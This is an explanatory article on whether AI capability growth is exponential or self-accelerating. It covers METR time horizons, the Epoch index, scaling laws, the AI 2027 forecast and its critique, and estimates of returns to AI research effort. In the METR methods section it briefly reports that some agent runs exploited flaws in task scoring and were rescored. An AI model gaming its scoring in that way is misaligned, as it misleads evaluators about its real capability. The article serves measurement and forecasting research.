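# Does AI capability compound? Growth trends, their measurement, and scaling laws for AI agents

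## What it means for AI capability to compound

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by testing each new model and plotting its score against its release date. Most of these models are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scores have climbed steeply on several of these plots since 2019. In the best-known plot, the length of task that AI agents can finish has doubled every few months. Agents are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line, which lets them carry out tasks with many steps on their own.

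People often call such growth "compounding", which tends to conflate a claim about the curve's shape with a claim about its cause. The first claim is that the quantity rises by a constant percentage per unit of time, which makes its growth exponential. The second is that the present level of the quantity helps to produce its further increase, which is what compounding properly means. AI capability would compound if, for example, today's models did part of the research that makes tomorrow's models better. A steep exponential curve can occur with or without this feedback.

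### The savings account and the grandmother

If $1,000 is left in a savings account that pays 10% a year, the balance grows to $1,100, then $1,210, then $1,331. The bank pays $110 in the second year instead of $100 because the first year's interest now earns interest too. If a grandmother deposits $1,000 for a child this year and makes each year's deposit 10% bigger than the last, the deposits are also $1,000, $1,100, $1,210 and $1,331. On a graph, the size of each deposit (not the running total) would follow the same line as the bank balance.

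We can tell the two apart by taking some of the money away. If we withdraw half the money from the savings account, next year's interest also halves, and the balance permanently stays at half of what it would have been. If the child spends a whole deposit on the day it arrives, the next one is still 10% bigger, because the grandmother's payments don't depend on what happened to the last one.

Suppose C is the quantity, t is the time in years, r is the growth rate and C₀ is the starting amount. The account follows dC/dt = rC, so its speed of growth depends on C itself. The deposit follows dC/dt = rC₀e^(rt), so its speed of growth depends on the date and not on C. Both equations have the same solution, C = C₀e^(rt), so extra points on the curve cannot show which equation produced it.

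In the case of AI, the grandmother is whoever pays for the inputs. If investors buy a fixed percentage more computing power every year for reasons of their own, and capability keeps step, then capability grows exponentially and nothing compounds. (If they buy more because the last model earned so much, there is a loop after all, only it runs through sales and chip orders instead of through research.)

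### Four growth curves

Suppose capability C starts at 1 and at first rises by 0.1 a year. Four standard equations fit this start but give different values later.

| Growth | Rate of change | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dC/dt = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| Exponential | dC/dt = 0.1C | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
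| Faster than exponential | dC/dt = 0.1C² | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | infinite at year 10 |
| S-shaped | dC/dt = 0.125C(1 − C/5) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.59 | 2.18 | 3.76 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage and so has a constant doubling time. At a continuous growth rate of 0.1 per year, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.1, or about 6.9 years.

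Faster-than-exponential growth has the general form dC/dt = rC^p with p above 1. The exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. At p = 2, doubling C quadruples dC/dt. In the table's example, C takes 5 years to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 years to reach 4, then 1.25 years to reach 8. Since 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 10, C passes every finite number before year 10. If C starts at 1, the equation makes it infinite at year 1/((p − 1)r). This date is very sensitive to p, and with p = 1.1 and the same r it moves from year 10 to year 100. No real quantity becomes infinite. The equation holds until something it leaves out, such as chips or electricity, runs short, so its usable prediction is that the doubling time shrinks.

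With p below 1, capability still speeds up its own growth, but less than proportionally. At p = 0.5, the same start leads to 4.00 in year 20, compared with 7.39 under exponential growth. This growth compounds but isn't exponential, unlike the grandmother's deposits, which grow exponentially but don't compound.

The S-shaped, or logistic, curve has the form dC/dt = sC(1 − C/K), where K is a ceiling on C. The factor in brackets shrinks towards zero as C approaches K. If K is 5, growth is fastest in year 11, when C reaches 2.5, and then slows.

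After two years all four quantities lie between 1.20 and 1.25, so a measurement error of 5% would hide the difference. Each curve begins as 1 + 0.1t, and they separate only through a term in t², which is small at first. A longer record soon rules out the straight line, but it does much less to distinguish an exponential from an S-curve with a distant ceiling. When the S-curve is at a hundredth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% below what it would be with no ceiling. A long and clean exponential record is therefore weak evidence that growth will not level off.

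### Three measures of capability

So far C has stood for "capability" without any explanation of how to measure it. Researchers mostly use one of three stand-ins.

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its staff record how long skilled people take on each task, fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a time horizon of two hours therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The measure does not depend on how long the agent itself runs. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every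 seven months.

A capability index gives each model one score, inferred from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Such an index is useful because individual benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It is related to item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. The method represents the score of model m on benchmark b as σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into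 a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Capability and difficulty enter that formula only as a difference, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes changes none either. Ho and colleagues therefore had to set the zero and the unit by hand, so they gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also acknowledge that no single number really captures what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their index scores implied, and worse on one that involves images.

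Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Pretraining loss is the average of this value over every token (a word or a fragment of one) in a long text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty was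 equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt prediction loss as a common yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he calls progress in prediction the key to understanding advances in AI. But loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good outputs, and those gains can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. During that period, capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5.

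Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version of the Epoch index (AECI), which shows even more clearly that models with similar loss can differ in capability. The Rupture Brief cites Anthropic's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, loss covers only one stage of training, and nobody can compare the numbers across labs because each lab uses its own test text.

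Whether capability growth counts as exponential depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' index scores rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. They also found that a model's index score, C, predicts its time horizon fairly well through the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). Under this formula, gaining 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling time of about four months. The same progress is therefore linear in index units and exponential in time horizon. A claim that capability grows exponentially needs to specify the unit, and exponential growth that appears only after conversion is a poor reason to infer a feedback loop.

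### Scaling laws and calendar trends

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from resources such as computing power (compute), data or running time. The classic ones predict pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that loss falls as compute to the power −0.050, provided the lab divides its compute well between model size and data. This relationship is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and some of the paper's trends span more than seven orders of magnitude.

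An exponent of −0.050 means steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula:

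L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from more than 400 training runs that a lab with more compute should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Part of the discrepancy arose because the 2020 experiments had not adapted the learning rate schedule to the length of each run.

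Hoffmann and colleagues then predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, would make better use of the same compute if trained on four times the data. They trained this model, named it Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The fit is less certain than the paper suggested, though. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the paper's confidence intervals. The slope can also differ between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

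Neither law includes time, so a trend in calendar time also depends on how fast compute grows. If a lab multiplies its compute by ten every year, the 2020 exponent implies that its loss falls by 11% a year. If money gets tight and compute only doubles each year, the loss falls by 3.4% a year, which breaks the calendar trend even though the law hasn't changed.

OpenAI's published record contains a break of the opposite kind. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish two explanations. OpenAI may have moved further along the same scaling law by using much more compute. Or it may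 have found better methods and data that reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress and shifts the law. Researchers often multiply compute by algorithmic progress to get effective compute. Either change could come from a compounding process if AI earned the money for the compute or did the research, but the loss curve does not show whether it did.

### Four views of the same curves

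Better data alone may not settle the disagreement over how soon advanced AI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about this. For example, people could interpret one finding from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* differently: growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

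People who expect a steady exponential can treat this as a single step from one constant rate to another, with the new doubling time as the best guide to what comes next. If AI progress feeds on itself, there should be further steps at shorter intervals as models take over more of the research. Those who think capability only follows its inputs would say that labs found a productive new use for compute, and that progress will slow when spending falls. Those who expect an S-curve would say that reinforcement learning is a young method whose easy gains come first and whose progress will eventually level off.

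The disagreement over whether AI capability compounds is partly about whether the doubling time has stayed constant, shrunk or begun to lengthen. The rest is about questions that call for experiments nobody has run in full, such as how much slower progress would be if researchers had to work without AI for a year, whether and how soon capability would stop growing if spending on compute did, and whether there is a ceiling and how near it is. The best-known curve measures capability by how long tasks take people, and that scale is also in doubt, because a task that takes a person twice as long may not be twice as hard for a machine.

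## The view that capability grows at a steady exponential rate

The simplest reading of the time-horizon chart is that AI agents improve by a constant percentage each year and will continue to do so. Such growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance, and people who hold this view extend the line to predict what agents will manage in two years. They base the prediction on how long and regular the record is, and on similar trends in other data, so they don't need to know what causes the growth. Most of the record comes from METR, so the case depends on how METR converts test results into a number of hours.

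### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures task length because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill any one step requires. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 are eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

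One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

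The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. They had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. The professionals had no background knowledge of each task, so a "two-hour task" is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

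Next, each agent attempted every task about eight times (METR now uses six runs). Software scored the runs. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. METR now also looks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and rescores them.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch index. The fit estimates h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The formula resembles item-response theory, except that it uses human completion time to set a task's difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

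### GPT-5 as a worked example

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The logistic function reaches 80% when its input is ln 4, or 1.386. The natural logarithm of 137 minutes divided by 25 minutes is 1.701. Dividing the first number by the second gives a β of 0.815, and the formula then yields a chance of success for any task length.

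| Human time | 10 min | 25 min | 1 h | 2 h 17 min | 8 h | 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's predicted success | 89% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 0.57. The decline is gradual, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes some day-long tasks and fails some ten-minute ones.

The 50% figure is an average across tasks and doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each one. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

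The 80% horizon is less of a separate measurement than it seems, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and can't bend differently at its top and bottom. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it usually fails, which flattens the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. GPT-5's would be about 29 seconds on its fitted curve, and measuring it properly would take a great many very short tasks.

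### Three releases, from seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, or nearly 12 doublings. They noted that o3 lay above the line and that progress since 2024 might be faster.

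In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the rest. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, the same as on the old tasks with models released later in 2025 included. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

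This set of tasks also soon became too easy to measure the newest models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is close to METR's estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the two models were hard to distinguish from the data. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

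*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November 2026. METR expects some of the new tasks to take people far longer than the old ones did. Others call for judgment, and models do worse on those. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and is about a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the human completion times behind these figures are estimates.

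A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. Doubling every seven months is therefore 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is 10-fold growth.

| Release | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
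| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | up to 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The next table lists the horizons of some landmark models. The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 release. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so its later estimates may differ from these.)

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
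| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

GPT-5's time horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes here but 2 hours 17 minutes in the worked example, mostly because METR changed its tasks.

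### How the Epoch index joins its benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a check that needs no human timings. It addresses the problem of comparing the difficulty of different tests, which the newsletter Understanding AI illustrates with two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored only 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam when the test came out, and Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but the scores don't show how much harder.

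Epoch AI's solution relies on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues' formula then gives these scores for three imaginary models:

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 73% | 1% |
| Y | 2 | 98% | 12% |
| Z | 3 | 99.8% | 50% |

The easy benchmark separates X from Y but barely separates Y from Z, while the hard one separates Y from Z by 38 points. Epoch AI has to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from the scores. It can do this because Y's two scores show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. Epoch AI can then place X and Z on one scale even if X never took the hard benchmark and Z never took the easy one. In the full index, a chain of such overlaps connects models from different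 years, so a poor link would distort the estimated distance between old and new models.

The linear rise that Ho and colleagues found in the best index score corresponds to a constant doubling time for the horizon, but the rise accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If the relationship between the two measures held throughout, that acceleration would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 3.7 months, which is very close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is encouraging, though both measures cover many of the same models and include software tasks.

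The index still distinguishes new models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models as the index's leaders in November 2026.

### The same method on other tasks

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. They again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the difference comes from how the benchmark measures human time. Its annotators estimated how long an engineer who already knew the code would need, and their estimates fell furthest below METR's timings on the easiest problems. This makes the horizons of weaker models too short, so later growth looks too fast. The result supports exponential growth but is weak evidence about its rate.

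In 2025 METR also estimated time horizons in domains outside its usual software tasks. It reports similar exponential trends but very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two domains grow at the same rate, the one with the shorter horizon lags by a fixed time. A domain with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is nearly four years if horizons double every seven months and about two years if they double every 3.6 months.

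METR's cross-domain estimates depend on assumptions about how long people would take to do each task. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that these assumptions are specific to each benchmark and become more fragile as benchmarks become more varied and open-ended. It instead infers each task's difficulty from how models perform on it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which comes from outside METR, covers 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape from scattered points that are mostly noise. Timing people was too expensive, so four language models predicted how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on every problem. The resulting horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months, with a confidence interval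 of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

METR's January estimate of the doubling time for roughly the same years is 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the two rates agree well. The levels are much less certain. The creator's own estimates for three of the problems were three to eight times lower than the language models' estimates. Adjusting for this gave a doubling time of 5.7 months.

### Reasons to trust the straight line

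Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their line than in the horizon of any one model. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, and a set with too many easy ones lengthens every model's horizon. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, every point on the logarithmic chart moves up by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about two years at the seven-month pace.

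*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the time humans take to complete tasks affects the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's professionals were unusually fast or slow, and accounting for their failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart suggests.

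The growth rate is also similar under some other measures of success. In the 2025 paper, horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, which are more like real work in features such as limited resources or changing conditions, but they improved on them at a similar pace.

METR also found that an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line on an ordinary axis or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. But most of the rapid growth came after that, so the comparison with the hyperbola is out of date. METR rejects an S-curve because growth hasn't slowed, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the ceiling the curve predicts. This is a good reason not to forecast with an S-curve, but there could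 still be a ceiling.

### Is the rate still steady?

The seven-month figure averages two periods with different growth rates. The horizon doubled about every 7.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about every 4.9 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below its interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole period on the old tasks.

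The growth estimate for the slower period is based on less data. It depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest in 2026, and on single-step tasks that take people seconds. But the Epoch index, which doesn't use METR's human times, also starts rising faster in 2024. This is evidence against the view that growth was always at the faster rate and a few old measurements are misleading.

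METR's choice of tasks explains some of the shortening in doubling time. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

The time-horizon scale may add to the effect. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so a modest improvement could move a model through that whole range. The best models passed through it between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. However, this can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when the horizon was well above that range and still doubled every 3.7 months.

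A constant rate since 2019 is therefore hard to defend. A more plausible version of the steady view is that the rate changed once, around 2024, and has been roughly constant since. The alternative is that the doubling time keeps shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which are consistent with this alternative.

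METR's later releases don't show doubling times continuing to shorten. The November 2026 doubling time of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days that METR reported in January for models since 2024, and almost the same as the 109 days on the old tasks. Because the tasks changed each time, this is weak evidence of a constant rate.

The WeirdML data also fit a single line. The doubling time was 5.3 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and 4.6 months from then until Claude Opus 4.6. If the second period starts three months later, with OpenAI's o1-preview, its doubling time is 6.5 months. Data from periods this short are too noisy to show whether growth is speeding up.

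The growth rate could change again, and forecasts are sensitive to it. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long-run trend and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, or one work week, so a working month is about two doublings away. Those doublings would take about seven months at the November pace, or 14 months if growth returns to the rate in the 2025 paper.

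## The view that AI progress feeds on itself and speeds up

Many forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, for two separate reasons. First, if each further doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last, the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially even if AI never did any research. Second, AI now does some of the work that improves AI, so better models may bring still better ones sooner. Only the second argument involves compounding. Forecasts often combine the two, but one can be wrong even if the other is right.

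### Fewer new skills per doubling

Someone who can finish a one-hour programming task may fail at a one-week project, which also requires planning and recovering from early mistakes. But a person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one. If AI is similar, doubling the length of the tasks it can complete should get easier as the tasks get longer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this argument. In April 2025, it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, although each step is roughly six doublings of task length.

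The forecasters also considered a more abstract argument. If an AI succeeds more than half the time at every task length, its 50% horizon is infinite, because its success rate never falls to 50%. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon on every date, so a horizon that becomes infinite must at some point grow faster than exponentially. However, people also fail more often on longer tasks, and METR scores agents on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people. An AI that matched people at every length could still have a finite horizon. The forecasters acknowledged this problem.

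In their faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. The first n doublings together take

4(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40(1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon after t months is H = H₀(1 − t/40)^(−6.58), where H₀ is the starting horizon. This solves the earlier equation dC/dt = rC^p with p at about 1.15. The table compares this growth with a constant doubling time of 4 months. Both start from 15 minutes, the forecast's 80% horizon for early 2025. A working year in the table is 2,000 hours.

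| Months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6 hours | 2 hours |
| 24 | 104 hours | 16 hours |
| 36 | about 470 working years | 128 hours |
| 40 | infinite | 256 hours |

After a year, the curves differ by less than the usual uncertainty in a single model's horizon, but two years later one of them has reached a horizon of several human careers.

### titotal's objection and the reply

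The best-known criticism of this curve is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. It derives the curve's equation from the forecast's verbal description and code. The curve becomes infinite after T₀/α, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The forecast's central values of 4.5 months and 10% give 45 months. T₀/α does not depend on the starting horizon or the horizon needed for a superhuman coder, so the formula guarantees that AI will pass any threshold by a fixed date. The forecasters had assumed the 10% without giving it any uncertainty.

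A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035. This test is a little unfair, because it gives an almost useless AI the doubling time of a much better one. Running the curve backwards from 15 minutes gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. But the 10% assumption still has little evidence behind it, and it determines when the curve reaches infinity.

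titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted closely. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. As for the claim that later doublings need fewer new skills, titotal suspects the opposite for language models, because the internet has far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

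The forecasters corrected some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and they argued that publishing the least bad model available lets others see and improve its assumptions. They had also given the faster-than-exponential curve less than half the probability. Their later version let the 10% vary.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since moved away from the time horizon for another reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledge that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to fully automate coding, and that disagreement over the shape of the curve leads to very different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

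The AI 2027 simulation also assumed that AI would help with research, and it sped up every curve to account for this, including the one labelled exponential. titotal ran that adjustment backwards and found it implied that progress at the start of the forecast was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

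Suppose a lab has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work the lab gets from its chips, and let E be all the research effort so far, with both starting at 1. If doubling E yields r doublings of S, then S = E^r. (This r is the returns to research effort, not the growth rate in the earlier equations.) Twice the efficiency means twice the AI labor, so effort accumulates in proportion to S:

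dE/dt = kS = kE^r

Here k is the initial pace of research, and r has the same role as p in the earlier equation. The second doubling of E takes twice as much new effort as the first, but the lab now has 2^r times as much AI labor, so the second doubling takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long.

| r | Time for each doubling of effort, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer |
| 1 | the same |
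| 1.2 | 13% shorter |
| 2 | half as long |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, and the percentage growth rate falls if r is below 1. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on, which lowers r. When r is 0.8, capability still compounds, but each round of improvement adds less to research than the next round requires.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how to estimate r from historical data when growth has been steady, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Effort includes staff and compute, weighted by how much labs spend on each. As a rough example, suppose staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.3-fold a year, while compute accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Effort then grows at a continuous rate of about 1.07 a year. The paper cites an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining is threefold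 a year, a continuous rate of 1.10, which makes r about 1.0. It also cites estimates of tenfold for the whole process of building a model, which would make r 2.1, and 1.5-fold for small models, which would make r 0.4.

Other published estimates straddle 1 as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects them alongside a new one.

| Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
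|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

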